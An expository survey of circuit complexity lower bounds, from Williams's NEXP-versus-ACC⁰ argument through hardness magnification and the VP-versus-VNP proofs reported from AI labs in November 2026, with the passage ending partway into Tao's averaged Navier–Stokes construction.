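Williams proved that NEXP is outside P/poly if, for every polynomial p, some algorithm decides satisfiability for circuits with n inputs and p(n) gates in about 2ⁿ/n¹⁰ steps. For 1,000 inputs, that allows about 10²⁷¹ steps, while exhaustive search takes about 10³⁰¹ evaluations. The algorithm can be much slower than polynomial time. This matters because no polynomial-time algorithm solves circuit satisfiability if P ≠ NP, which Williams admits looks depressing for anyone hoping to prove P ≠ NP by analyzing circuits.

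### The contradiction

Suppose that such an algorithm exists and that every problem in NEXP has polynomial-size circuits. Take any problem whose certificates a machine can check in 2ⁿ steps. Williams's argument gives a machine that does the same job in about 2ⁿ/n² steps:

1. Translate the input into a 3-SAT formula that is satisfiable exactly when the answer is yes. The formula has more than 2ⁿ conditions, too many to write down in the time available, but a small circuit can produce condition number i when given i.
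2. Guess a compressed certificate. Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Avi Wigderson proved in 2002 that if NEXP is in P/poly, every yes-answer has a certificate that is the truth table of a polynomial-size circuit. The machine guesses such a circuit, W, which outputs the value of variable number j when given j.
3. Build a circuit D that takes i, looks up condition i, runs W on its three variables and outputs 1 if the condition fails. If condition 5 is "x₃ OR NOT x₆ OR x₉" and W gives these variables the values 0, 1 and 0, then D outputs 1 on input 5.
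4. Run the satisfiability algorithm on D. The guessed assignment satisfies the whole formula exactly when no input makes D output 1. D has only slightly more than n inputs, and the factor n¹⁰ is large enough to absorb the difference.

This contradicts the nondeterministic time hierarchy theorem, which implies that some problems checkable in 2ⁿ steps are not checkable in 2ⁿ/n² steps. Ordinary diagonalization doesn't prove this theorem, because a machine that checks certificates has no quick way to reverse another machine's answer. Stanislav Žák's 1983 proof delays the reversal. His machine H runs on strings of ones, with lengths from t to about 2ᵗ. On each string but the longest, H copies the answer that a faster machine M gives on the next longer string. On the longest, H has time to try every certificate that M could accept at length t, and it gives the opposite of M's answer at length t.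 If H and M always agreed, M would give the same answer at every length, but this is impossible because H's answer on the longest string is the opposite of M's answer on the shortest.

### The algorithm for ACC⁰

Williams found a suitable satisfiability algorithm for ACC⁰ circuits, but nobody has found one for general circuits. His algorithm takes about 2^(n − n^ε) steps, where ε > 0 depends on the circuits' depth and counting gates.

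The algorithm picks k of the input bits, with k about n^ε. It makes one copy of the circuit for each of the 2ᵏ ways to set those bits and joins the copies with an OR gate. The new circuit is satisfiable exactly when the old one is, but it has only n − k inputs.

It then rewrites the new circuit as a polynomial followed by a lookup table. Andrew Yao, and later Richard Beigel and Jun Tarui, had shown that the output of an ACC⁰ circuit depends only on the value of a certain polynomial with integer coefficients. This polynomial has many more terms than the circuit has gates, but still far fewer than 2^(n−k) if k is small enough.

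Finally, the algorithm evaluates the polynomial on all inputs at once. For example, the coefficients of 3 + 2x + y − 4xy for the terms 1, x, y and xy are 3, 2, 1, −4. Adding each entry without x to its partner with x gives 3, 5, 1, −3. Doing the same for y gives 3, 5, 4, 2, the polynomial's values at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). The algorithm makes one pass through the list for each variable, so it needs at most (n − k)·2^(n−k) additions, which is less than 2ⁿ by a factor of nearly 2ᵏ.

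The proof by contradiction can use this algorithm only if the circuit D is also an ACC⁰ circuit. If NEXP were in ACC⁰, P would be too, so every polynomial-size circuit would have an equivalent ACC⁰ circuit. The machine can guess the one equivalent to D and check it gate by gate with the same satisfiability algorithm.

### How the proof gets past each barrier

With Aaronson and Wigderson's oracle for NEXP, every problem in NEXP has small circuits, even when the NEXP machines can query the oracle's low-degree extension. These circuits only flip some bits and make one query, so they have constant depth. Williams's theorem is therefore false when both the machines and the circuits have this oracle, so his proof neither relativizes nor algebrizes. The satisfiability algorithm is one step that fails, because a polynomial that agrees with an oracle gate can have exponentially many terms, and a circuit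 containing such a gate can make a satisfying input hard to find.

The proof does not seem to be natural either, because it ends with a diagonal argument about one specially built problem and does not identify a property that random functions share. The natural-proofs barrier also may not apply to ACC⁰, since nobody knows whether these circuits can compute pseudorandom functions. If they cannot, a natural proof of the same theorem may exist.

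### From exponential to quasi-polynomial time

NEXP is a very large class, and researchers would like a hard problem that is easier to describe or check. In 2018 Murray and Williams, in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Nondeterministic Quasi-Polytime*, extended the result on compressed certificates to much smaller classes. They proved that if every problem in NP has circuits of size nᵏ for some fixed k, then every input of length n whose answer is yes has a certificate that a circuit of size n^O(k³) can represent. They proved a similar result for NQP, the class of problems whose certificates a machine can check in n^((log n)^c) steps for some constant c. It follows that NQP is not in ACC⁰.

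The lower bound stops at NQP because the satisfiability algorithm saves too little time for NP. If checking a certificate takes 2^ℓ steps, D has about ℓ inputs, and the algorithm saves a factor of 2^(ℓ^ε). This saving must exceed the size of D, which is polynomial in n. Suppose ε = ½. For a problem in NQP with ℓ = (log n)⁴, the saving is 2^((log n)²) = n^(log n), which exceeds every polynomial. For a problem in NP, ℓ is only a constant times log n. With n = 2¹⁰⁰ and ℓ = 400, the saving is 2²⁰, much smaller than n. A lower bound for NP would need an algorithm that reduces the exponent by a fixed fraction.

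### A lower bound from the 3-SAT claim

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a 3-SAT algorithm that the method could use. Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way*, credit the algorithm with the first superlinear lower bound on general circuits for Eᴺᴾ, the class of problems solvable in 2^O(n) steps with an oracle for NP. Some problem in this class needs at least a constant times n√log n gates at infinitely many input lengths.

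Wu and Wang (2026), in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*, begin with a problem that takes a long time to check and translate it into 3-SAT as before. The hard function takes j and outputs the j-th bit of the formula's first satisfying assignment in alphabetical order. A machine with an NP oracle can find this assignment one bit at a time, asking whether any satisfying assignment starts with the bits found so far. The function is therefore in Eᴺᴾ, and the proof doesn't need a theorem about compressed certificates.

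Suppose this function had circuits with s gates. A machine could guess such a circuit, build D, and write D as a 3-SAT formula whose number of variables is proportional to s + n. The claimed algorithm would then check the guess in 2^O(s/√log s) steps. If s is at most a small multiple of n√log n, this is fewer than 2^(n/2) steps, which contradicts the time hierarchy theorem.

The gain over a linear bound is small, since √log n is only 10 when n = 2¹⁰⁰. Chukhin and colleagues list a bound of n log n for Eᴺᴾ as still open. The new bound also depends on OpenAI's algorithm being correct. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster version of the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The algorithm is therefore useless in practice, but this doesn't weaken the lower bound, which only requires the algorithm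 to be fast on sufficiently large inputs.

*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) confirms that no superlinear lower bound on general circuits is known for NP. The record lower bound for a function in P is 3.5n − o(n) gates, from a 2026 preprint by Mishra and Santhanam, up from about 3.1n. The earlier records used gate elimination, which sets an input bit to a constant, counts how many gates this makes unnecessary, and repeats. In 2016 Alexander Golovnev, Edward Hirsch, Alexander Knop and Alexander Kulikov proved a barrier for this method, showing that it cannot give a bound beyond some constant multiple of n if each round sets only a fixed number of bits.

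Bounds for restricted circuits are larger. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR* (Nag, 2026) considers two-layer circuits whose gates compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a threshold. It claims that some problem in Eᴺᴾ requires nearly n³ wires, even for circuits that are right on only slightly more than half of inputs.

### Hardness magnification

A lower bound only a little above n√log n would imply much stronger bounds elsewhere if it applied to the right problem. In 2018 Igor Oliveira and Rahul Santhanam found several problems for which a weak lower bound has this effect, which they named hardness magnification. One example is the minimum circuit size problem, which asks whether a function, given as a truth table, has a circuit with at most s gates. For some versions of this problem, a bound slightly above linear would imply P ≠ NP.

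Lijie Chen, Ce Jin and Williams showed in 2019 that the effect holds for every sparse set in NP. A set of strings is sparse here if it has at most 2ᵐ members of length n, where m grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. If deciding membership in some sparse set in NP requires more than n^(1+ε) gates for some ε > 0, then for every k, some problem in NP requires more than nᵏ gates.

To see why, suppose the conclusion is false, so every problem in NP has circuits with at most nᵏ gates for one fixed k. Then any sparse set S in NP has small circuits.

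1. Give each string a fingerprint. A linear-size circuit can encode the input so that any two different strings have encodings that differ in at least a fixed fraction of positions, say a tenth. Keep only a few positions of the encoding. If S has at most 2¹⁰⁰ members, each a million bits long, some choice of about 1,310 positions gives every member a different fingerprint.
2. For each position i of the input, ask whether S has a member with the same fingerprint and the same i-th bit. Accept if every answer is yes.

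If the input is in S, every answer is yes. If it is not, at most one member of S shares its fingerprint, and that member differs from the input in some bit, so at least one answer is no. Each question is an NP problem, because the member serves as part of a certificate. The questions are short enough to pad to length n^(ε/2k), so the assumed circuits need only about n^(ε/2) gates for each one. All n questions take about n^(1+ε/2) gates, fewer than the supposed lower bound.

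### The locality barrier

This looked promising because researchers had already proved bounds of the required size for problems that seemed easier, at least against some restricted circuits. But in 2020 Chen, Shuichi Hirahara, Oliveira, Ján Pich, Ninad Rajgopal and Santhanam explained why those proofs would not carry over.

The construction above needs no assumption if a circuit may use gates that each compute an arbitrary function of a few bits. In the example, a million gates with about 1,310 fingerprint bits each can answer all the questions. The sparse set then has circuits of nearly linear size, so the required lower bound is false for circuits with these gates. These circuits are a countermodel, so any proof of the bound that would still work with such gates must fail.

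Many known proofs still work. The parity argument, for example, fixes most of the input bits at random, which usually leaves a gate that reads only a few bits with almost none free, whatever function it computes. The locality barrier therefore blocks direct adaptations of this and several other methods, but it leaves room for a proof that uses what the small gates compute. The same six researchers also showed that slightly superlinear bounds for certain versions of the minimum circuit size problem would imply that no natural proof against P/poly exists.

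### Symmetric exponential time

Chen, Hirahara and Hanlin Ren proved in 2023 that symmetric exponential time requires circuits of size about 2ⁿ/n, nearly the maximum for any function of n bits. They state that their proofs relativize, so this old kind of argument turned out to be stronger than expected.

In this class, two provers argue for opposite answers, and each sends one message without seeing the other's. A verifier reads both and decides within 2^O(n) steps. The prover who is right must have a message that wins whatever the opponent sends. The best previous bound was half-exponential, even for the larger class of exponential time with one existential quantifier followed by one universal quantifier.

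The proof solves a relative of the Missing-String problem. Given a circuit C that takes n bits and outputs 2n bits, the task is to find a string that C never outputs. As with Missing-String, when C's outputs are the truth tables of small circuits, such a string is the truth table of a hard function.

Oliver Korten had found a procedure in 2021 that cuts a long string f into blocks of n bits and pairs neighboring blocks. It replaces each pair with the first n-bit input that makes C output that pair, then repeats this on the shorter string until one block remains. If a pair has no such input, C never outputs that pair. Otherwise, C can regenerate all of f from the last block. Zeyong Li, who simplified the proof soon afterwards, let f list every string of 2n bits. Since C never outputs some of these strings, the procedure must find one.

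The list is too long to send, but each replacement determines everything below it, so a prover can record the work done before the failure in a few n-bit strings. If the two provers' records differ, the verifier runs C repeatedly to trace the difference back towards f. It finds a block that doesn't match f, a pair for which one prover did not choose the first possible input, or an input for a pair that supposedly had none. Any of these shows the verifier which prover is wrong.

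The verifier and provers use only C's outputs, so the argument still works if C contains oracle gates. Symmetric exponential time therefore has no small circuits relative to any oracle, although NEXP does relative to some. The relativization barrier was correct about the questions it covered, but no theorem had shown that relativizing methods could not settle this one.

Later work proved near-maximum bounds for other classes. *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries* (Ren and Williams, 2026) proves one for exponential-time machines that can query an oracle for MA-type problems and receive one extra bit of information for each input length.

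### Results about arithmetic circuits

Chukhin and colleagues came close to such a bound for NE, the class of problems whose certificates can be checked in 2^O(n) steps. They proved that either some problem in NE needs circuits of size at least 2ⁿ/(2n), or a version of VP ≠ VNP holds. VP ≠ VNP is the counterpart of P ≠ NP for arithmetic circuits, whose gates add and multiply. If the proofs of VP ≠ VNP that OpenAI and Anthropic announced later in November are correct, the second alternative is true, so the theorem gives no information about NE.

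On 24 November OpenAI posted nine more papers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. One of them claims a lower bound for arithmetic circuits that multiply two n × n matrices. The usual method takes about n³ operations. By 2024 the best known exponent was about 2.371, and many mathematicians thought it might be possible to bring it arbitrarily close to 2. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports the paper's claim that every such circuit needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are free. OpenAI also claims a matching upper bound, which would make the exponent exactly 2.25.

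Like Williams's argument, the proof shows that one efficient computation would make possible another that is known to be impossible. Faster matrix multiplication would give circuits that check whether several separate lists contain repeated entries, and those circuits would be smaller than a known lower bound allows. The natural-proofs theorem concerns lower bounds above every polynomial for Boolean circuits, so it doesn't apply to a result of this kind. The Lean version of the proof covers only circuits without division. When OpenAI published the paper, nobody had announced an independent review.

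## The algebraic version of P versus NP, 1979–2026

In 1979 Leslie Valiant proposed a counterpart of P versus NP for polynomials. He conjectured that VP, a class of polynomials that are easy to compute by adding and multiplying, is smaller than VNP, a class of exponentially long sums of such polynomials. Complexity theorists hoped that this would be easier to prove than P ≠ NP, but they ran into new barriers. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof.

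### The determinant and the permanent

The determinant and the permanent of a square matrix are computed from the same products, each of which takes one entry from every row, with no two from the same column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the other half. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) gives the example of rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), where the determinant is 4 − 6 = −2 and the permanent is 4 + 6 = 10.

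A 20 × 20 matrix has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The minus signs make so many cancellations possible that about n⁴ additions and multiplications are enough for the determinant, or 160,000 for n = 20. The permanent has no known shortcut of this kind. One of the best methods is Herbert Ryser's formula, which for a 2 × 2 matrix is

ad + bc = (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd.

In general it has one term for every selection of columns, so it takes about n² × 2ⁿ operations, or 420 million for n = 20.

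If a matrix contains only zeros and ones, its permanent counts the ways to match every row with a different column using only the ones. Deciding whether such a matching exists is in P, but Valiant proved that counting the matchings is as hard as counting the certificates of any NP problem.

### VP and VNP

An arithmetic circuit starts from variables and constants, combines them with addition and multiplication gates, and can reuse intermediate results. A member of VP is a sequence of polynomials, one for each n, whose number of variables, degree and circuit size all grow at most polynomially with n. Degree needs its own limit because a small circuit can compute a polynomial of high degree. For example, ten multiplications turn x into x¹⁰²⁴ by repeated squaring. The determinant is in VP.

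A member of VNP is a sum

f(x) = Σ g(x, e),

where g is in VP and e runs over all settings of polynomially many extra variables to 0 or 1. Ryser's formula puts the permanent in this form. Let eⱼ be 1 if column j is in the selection and 0 if not. Then g adds up the selected entries in each row, multiplies the row totals together, and multiplies the result by (2eⱼ − 1) for every column to get the sign right. For the matrix above, the four settings give 0, −3, −8 and 21, which add up to 10.

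The extra variables act as the certificate does in NP. But VNP involves summing the results for all certificates rather than checking whether one of them works, so it is closer to counting than to NP.

Valiant also proved that every polynomial in VNP is the permanent of some matrix of polynomial size whose entries are variables and constants. VP therefore equals VNP exactly when the permanent has polynomial-size circuits. The exception is arithmetic of characteristic 2, where 1 + 1 = 0 and subtraction is therefore the same as addition. The permanent then equals the determinant, which is easy to compute.

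The conjecture is related to an older problem, how large a matrix must be for its determinant to equal the n × n permanent, which can be stated without circuits. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), changing the sign of b turns the determinant, ad − bc, into the permanent, ad + bc. No choice of signs does this for 3 × 3 matrices, but the 3 × 3 permanent is the determinant of a 7 × 7 matrix of variables and constants. In general, the n × n permanent is the determinant of such a matrix of size 2ⁿ − 1. If VP ≠ VNP, no construction of polynomial size exists. According to *The algebraic cost of a boolean sum* (2025), the best known lower bound on the size was n²/2, so for n = 10 the smallest possible size was known only to lie between 50 and 1,023.

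### Practice for P versus NP

*Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory* (2024) describes Valiant's conjecture as a version of P ≠ NP. The conjecture looked easier to prove because arithmetic circuits are more limited than Boolean ones. An arithmetic circuit has to produce the right polynomial, and so the right value for every possible input, while a Boolean circuit only has to be right on zeros and ones. A Boolean circuit can therefore treat x² and x as the same thing, and it can also operate on the individual binary digits of a number.

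In 2000 Peter Bürgisser connected the two problems by proving that if some problem in NP is outside P/poly, then VP ≠ VNP over every finite number system. If the permanent had small arithmetic circuits, Boolean circuits could simulate them and use them to count certificates. Over the complex numbers, an arithmetic circuit may contain constants that no Boolean circuit can store. Bürgisser's proof replaces them with whole numbers modulo a suitable prime, and it needs a generalized Riemann hypothesis to guarantee that a small enough prime exists. That hypothesis concerns number fields and is broader than the one for Dirichlet L-functions that Alpöge's proof covers. Assuming that hypothesis where it is needed, a proof of P ≠ NP by way of circuits would also prove Valiant's conjecture, so it made sense to try the conjecture first.

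Progress on general arithmetic circuits was slow. In 1983 Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved that computing x₁ⁿ + … + xₙⁿ takes at least a constant times n log n operations, and for decades nobody proved a better bound for an explicit polynomial of this kind. Researchers proved stronger bounds for restricted circuits. In 2021 Nutan Limaye, Srikanth Srinivasan and Sébastien Tavenas proved that constant-depth arithmetic circuits need more than polynomial size to compute the determinant. At the time, nobody could even rule out that polynomial-size, constant-depth Boolean circuits with majority gates can solve every problem in NEXP.

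### Geometric complexity theory

In 2001 Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni proposed geometric complexity theory, a program for separating the permanent from the determinant and eventually P from NP. They aimed to avoid the natural-proofs barrier by using symmetry. Permuting the rows or columns of a matrix doesn't change its permanent, and neither does multiplying the rows by numbers whose product is 1. Together, such symmetries determine the permanent up to a constant factor. A random polynomial has almost no symmetries, so an argument that depends on them doesn't apply to random polynomials and need not satisfy the largeness condition.

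The program takes the determinant of an m × m matrix and considers every polynomial that one can get from it by a linear change of variables. It then adds all the limits of such polynomials. Limits can matter. For example,

((x + εy)³ − x³)/(3ε) = x²y + εxy² + ε²y³/3,

which approaches x²y as ε shrinks to zero. So x²y is a limit of combinations of two cubes, although no combination of two cubes equals it. Mulmuley and Sohoni conjectured that even with limits included, the permanent of an n × n matrix is out of reach unless m grows faster than every polynomial in n. Since the permanent has degree n and the determinant has degree m, they first multiply the permanent by the (m − n)th power of an extra variable. This step is called padding.

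To show that the padded permanent is not in the determinant's set of polynomials, one can compare the functions on that set with the functions on the set built the same way from the padded permanent. Representation theory, the study of how symmetries act on spaces, breaks each collection of functions into irreducible pieces of different types. If the padded permanent were in the determinant's set, its whole set would be too, and every type would appear at least as often for the determinant as for the permanent. A type that appears more often for the permanent is a multiplicity obstruction, and it proves that the padded permanent is not in the determinant's set. If that type doesn't appear for the determinant at all, it is an occurrence obstruction. Occurrence obstructions looked easier to find because one only has to show that the type is absent for the determinant, without counting. Mulmuley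 and Sohoni proposed using them to prove their conjecture.

In 2016 Bürgisser, Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova proved that occurrence obstructions can't establish the conjecture. If m is at least n²⁵, every type that appears for the padded permanent also appears for the determinant. Occurrence obstructions therefore can't show that the permanent needs determinants of size greater than n²⁵, but the conjecture requires a lower bound above every polynomial.

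This happens because of the padding. When m is much larger than n, most of the padded permanent is a power of one variable, so only types of a very lopsided shape can appear. Bürgisser and colleagues showed that all such types also appear for the determinant, largely by examining very simple polynomials in its set, such as padded sums of powers. Their argument uses only the permanent's degree and number of variables, so it applies to any other polynomial of the same size, however hard. Unlike the natural-proofs barrier, it does not rely on an unproven assumption.

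A program designed to avoid one barrier had run into another, but the theorem rules out only the program's simplest version and does not rule out multiplicity obstructions. In 2019 Julian Dörfler, Ikenmeyer and Panova found a smaller problem of the same sort that can be solved with multiplicity obstructions but not with occurrence obstructions.

### Algebraic natural proofs

In 2017, Michael Forbes, Amir Shpilka and Ben Lee Volk proposed an algebraic counterpart of the natural-proofs barrier, as did Joshua Grochow, Mrinal Kumar, Michael Saks and Shubhangi Saraf. Both groups used the list of a polynomial's coefficients in place of a truth table.

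School algebra gives a small example of the kind of proof they had in mind. The polynomial ax² + bxy + cy² is the square of a linear expression over the complex numbers exactly when b² − 4ac = 0. For (2x + 3y)² = 4x² + 12xy + 9y², b² − 4ac is 144 − 144 = 0. For xy it is 1, so xy is not a square. If squares count as the easy polynomials, b² − 4ac is a distinguisher, meaning a nonzero polynomial in the coefficients that is zero for every easy polynomial. Showing that a distinguisher is not zero for some polynomial proves that the polynomial is hard, which is a lower bound.

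Most known lower bounds for arithmetic circuits have this form. Their proofs arrange a polynomial's coefficients in a matrix and show that the matrix has low rank for every easy polynomial. The rank is the largest number of rows of which none is a combination of the others. When the rank is low, certain determinants are zero, and those determinants serve as distinguishers.

An algebraically natural proof is one whose distinguisher has circuits of size polynomial in the number of coefficients. That number can be very large, such as 184,756 for polynomials of degree at most 10 in 10 variables. Largeness holds automatically because the distinguisher is a nonzero polynomial, and a nonzero polynomial is nonzero at almost every point.

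The barrier would follow if every efficient distinguisher were nonzero on some polynomial in VP, because no efficient algebraic test could then distinguish easy polynomials from random ones. Forbes, Shpilka and Volk proved this condition for several restricted kinds of distinguisher, but nobody has proved it in general. The Boolean barrier relies on pseudorandom functions, which cryptographers have independent reasons to believe exist. The usual constructions of these functions work on bits and become polynomials of very high degree when translated into arithmetic, so they don't establish the algebraic barrier.

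Later work gave evidence on both sides. In 2020 Prerona Chatterjee, Kumar, C. Ramya, Ramprasad Saptharishi and Anamay Tengse showed that efficient distinguishers do exist for the polynomials in VP whose coefficients are small whole numbers, such as −1, 0 and 1. They also found such distinguishers for VNP with the same restriction, but these are zero on the permanent too, so they can't show that it is hard. *If VNP is hard, then so are equations for it* (Kumar, Ramya and colleagues, 2020) showed that if the permanent needs circuits of exponential size, no efficient distinguisher is zero on all of VNP.

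If an efficient distinguisher for all of VP exists, it must be nonzero on some polynomial in VNP, which would make it a natural proof of Valiant's conjecture. If none exists, the barrier holds. Nobody knew which was true before November 2026, so people who avoided rank methods because of the barrier were relying on a guess.

The evidence against rank methods used on their own was firmer. In 2018 Klim Efremenko, Ankit Garg, Rafael Oliveira and Avi Wigderson proved, without any unproven assumptions, that a broad family of these methods can't give more than a linear lower bound on the rank of three-dimensional tables of numbers, or tensors. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of simple products that add up to it, and the difficulty of matrix multiplication depends on such ranks.

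### The proofs of November 2026

Anthropic released its proof about six hours before OpenAI, according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. Anthropic's paper is about 70 pages long and names an internal research version of Claude as its only author. kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* reports that the Lean version has roughly 73,000 lines.

Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives both lower bounds on the size of arithmetic circuits for the n × n permanent:

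| Paper | Lower bound | The same bound as a power of n, with the hidden constant set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) | n^((log n)^(1/3)) |
| OpenAI | exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))) | n^((log n)^(1/4)) |

The exponents in the last column grow without limit, though very slowly, so both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial. At n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ the bounds are n¹⁰ and about n^5.6. The best known circuits are far larger, with size about 2ⁿ, and the true size could be anywhere in between. The bounds also fall far short of the exponential hardness that Kumar and colleagues assumed.

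Both results hold in every characteristic except 2. According to kv.by, Anthropic's paper covers characteristic 2 with a different polynomial, the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial, which consists of the terms of the permanent that trace a single round trip through all n points. For n = 3 it is a₁₂a₂₃a₃₁ + a₁₃a₃₂a₂₁. This polynomial is among the hardest in VNP over every number system, and the paper claims a bound of the same kind for it. The paper also claims that its bounds hold for circuits that only approximate the polynomials. If that is right, the strengthened conjecture of Mulmuley and Sohoni follows too, because small determinants have small circuits, so a limit of small determinants is also a limit of small circuits.

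Fortnow outlines Anthropic's argument in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with William Gasarch. The proof uses a variant of the asymptotic spectrum, which Strassen invented in the 1980s to study matrix multiplication. Strassen wanted to know when many copies of one tensor can be converted into about as many copies of another. Joining two matrices as separate blocks adds their ranks, and replacing each entry of one matrix by that entry times the other matrix multiplies their ranks. Tensors have many measures of size that behave like matrix rank in these ways, and Strassen's answer is that together they determine which conversions are possible.

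In Anthropic's proof, the variant splits the problem into two cases. A rank argument handles one and diagonalization handles the other. Aaronson, going by the little he had understood within a day, thought the two companies' techniques looked similar. Both proofs carry out a difficult "compression" or "shortening" and end by diagonalizing.

Diagonalization is probably useful here because of the compression. Small circuits can compute only a tiny fraction of all polynomials, so it is easy to show that some polynomials need large circuits. The hard part is finding one in VNP, since a construction that avoids every small circuit in turn normally takes too much computation to define. The proofs of Vinodchandran's bound for PP and Williams's bound for NEXP overcome a similar difficulty by assuming that small circuits exist and using them to shorten a long computation. The new proofs seem to follow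 the same general plan, though nobody has yet published a detailed comparison.

### Checking the proofs

Root.cz reports that Anthropic's Lean proof passed three independently written checkers. At release, Anthropic wrote in its documentation that "No human mathematician has checked the proof", as quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. As of 25 November, only AI systems had compared the formal statements with the paper's claims, according to Naru News.

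For a theorem like this one, the comparison takes much less work than reading the proof, because the definitions of VP, VNP and the permanent are short. Experts mostly treated the result as proved. Gasarch wrote on 29 November, in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), that both companies had proved it. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still called it a claim in December. An error in the main theorem now seems unlikely, but mathematicians are only beginning to work out why the proof succeeds, and that reason is what matters for the barriers.

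### Whether the barriers were right

The natural-proofs theorem of 1994 is about Boolean circuits, so it never applied directly to Valiant's conjecture. Aaronson thinks diagonalization should let the new proofs avoid barriers of this type, as it does for Boolean circuits. Even the rank argument in Anthropic's proof need not produce a distinguisher that is zero on all of VP, because it has to work in only one of the two cases, and that case supplies extra information.

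If this reading is correct, the proofs don't test the algebraic barrier. A natural proof of Valiant's conjecture would have shown that the barrier was false, but a proof by other means leaves open whether efficient distinguishers for VP exist.

It is less clear how relativization applies. One of Aaronson's readers asked whether the 1975 barrier has a version for arithmetic circuits. Aaronson expects there is an explanation for how the proofs evade such a barrier but wrote that he couldn't yet give it. One possible version would give every circuit an extra gate that computes some very powerful polynomial. If VP equals VNP with some such gate, each proof must contain a step that fails when the gate is present, and finding that step would show which facts about addition and multiplication the proof depends on.

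Neither proof uses geometric complexity theory. Anthropic's proof uses "essentially no algebraic geometry", according to Computational Complexity, and Fortnow could not say what this means for the program's future. The theorem of Bürgisser, Ikenmeyer and Panova remains correct, since it ruled out only occurrence obstructions. But the reason for building such an elaborate program now looks weaker, because its founders turned to the permanent's symmetries partly to avoid natural proofs, and a proof that ends in diagonalization avoids them more simply.

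There is little evidence that a barrier had wrongly kept people away from this route. The algebraic barrier counted against rank methods but not against diagonalization. Diagonalization's reputation had suffered since 1975, which may have made some people less willing to try it on polynomials. But Baker, Gill and Solovay had not ruled out combining diagonalization with other steps, and Fortnow published a survey of the technique in 2000. The missing part seems to have been the compression, which nobody had found, although no barrier ruled it out.

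### Why P versus NP is still open

Bürgisser's theorem carries lower bounds from Boolean circuits to arithmetic ones, and nobody knows how to go the other way. The new bounds don't rule out a small Boolean circuit that computes the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones by manipulating binary digits in a way that has no arithmetic counterpart.

Fortnow also explains that even the literal Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP is weaker than the statement that NP is outside P/poly. Any circuit in VP has an equivalent one of polynomial size and depth only about (log n)², so the Boolean counterpart is that such circuits cannot count the certificates of NP problems. This is a weaker statement because it concerns a harder task and a more restricted kind of circuit. Proving it would still be a major result, but VP ≠ VNP does not imply it.

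He illustrates the difference in power by asking a similar question about two kinds of circuit. Deciding whether a Boolean circuit ever outputs 1 is among the hardest problems in NP, even for circuits with one layer of ORs feeding an AND. Deciding whether a circuit in VP computes anything other than the zero polynomial is easy to do by testing random points, because a nonzero polynomial of low degree is zero at only a small fraction of points. The sumcheck protocol catches dishonest provers for the same reason. Williams's method turns algorithms that analyze circuits into lower bounds, so the fact that this question is easier for arithmetic circuits suggests that lower bounds are easier to prove for them too.

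Experts disagree about how much closer a proof of P ≠ NP now is. Varun Kanade of Oxford told РБК-Україна that the results may bring a solution nearer but will probably need to be combined with new approaches. Aaronson had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the 3-SAT announcements, and he raised it to 96% after these proofs. According to Root.cz, he wrote in a later post that he felt for the first time that a proof might not be far off. By then, several of the new results seemed to share a framework based on tensors. Fortnow considers P versus NP "far out of reach for man or machine", because nothing in the new technique deals with the full power of Boolean computation. His argument is more specific because it identifies a missing step. The speed of recent progress is a reason to expect that someone will find such a step, but it doesn't indicate what the step would be.

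## Tao's averaged Navier–Stokes equation, 2014

Regularity for the Navier–Stokes equations means that a smooth flow never blows up. People who tried to prove it relied mainly on the fluid's energy balance and on general upper bounds on how strongly the fluid can act on itself. Tao (2014), in *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, altered the equations so that both tools still work, then constructed a smooth initial flow that blows up under the altered equations. These tools alone therefore can't prove regularity. Unlike the natural-proofs theorem, this result needs no unproved assumption.

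### The equation

For a fluid that fills all of three-dimensional space, in units where the viscosity is 1, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = Δu − ∇p, with div u = 0.

Here u is the velocity, an arrow attached to every point x at every time t. The term ∂u/∂t is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point, and (u·∇)u accounts for the fluid carrying its own velocity as it moves. The Laplacian Δu compares the velocity at a point with the average around it and represents viscosity, which evens out those differences. The condition div u = 0 means that as much fluid flows into any small region as flows out. The pressure p pushes the fluid in whatever way keeps this true.

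The pressure can be eliminated. Any velocity field is the sum of a divergence-free field and the gradient of some function, and an operation called the Leray projection, P, keeps only the divergence-free part. Applying P to both sides removes ∇p and leaves

∂u/∂t = Δu + B(u,u), where B(u,u) = −P((u·∇)u).

The first term on the right is linear and the second is quadratic, so doubling the velocity doubles the viscosity term but quadruples the B term. B(u,v) can take two different fields and is linear in each.

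### The energy identity

The kinetic energy of the fluid is ½∫|u|² dx. Write ⟨v,w⟩ for the integral of v·w over all of space. The energy then changes at the rate

⟨∂u/∂t, u⟩ = ⟨Δu, u⟩ + ⟨B(u,u), u⟩.

Integrating by parts turns the first term on the right into −∫|∇u|² dx, which is never positive, because viscosity can only remove energy.

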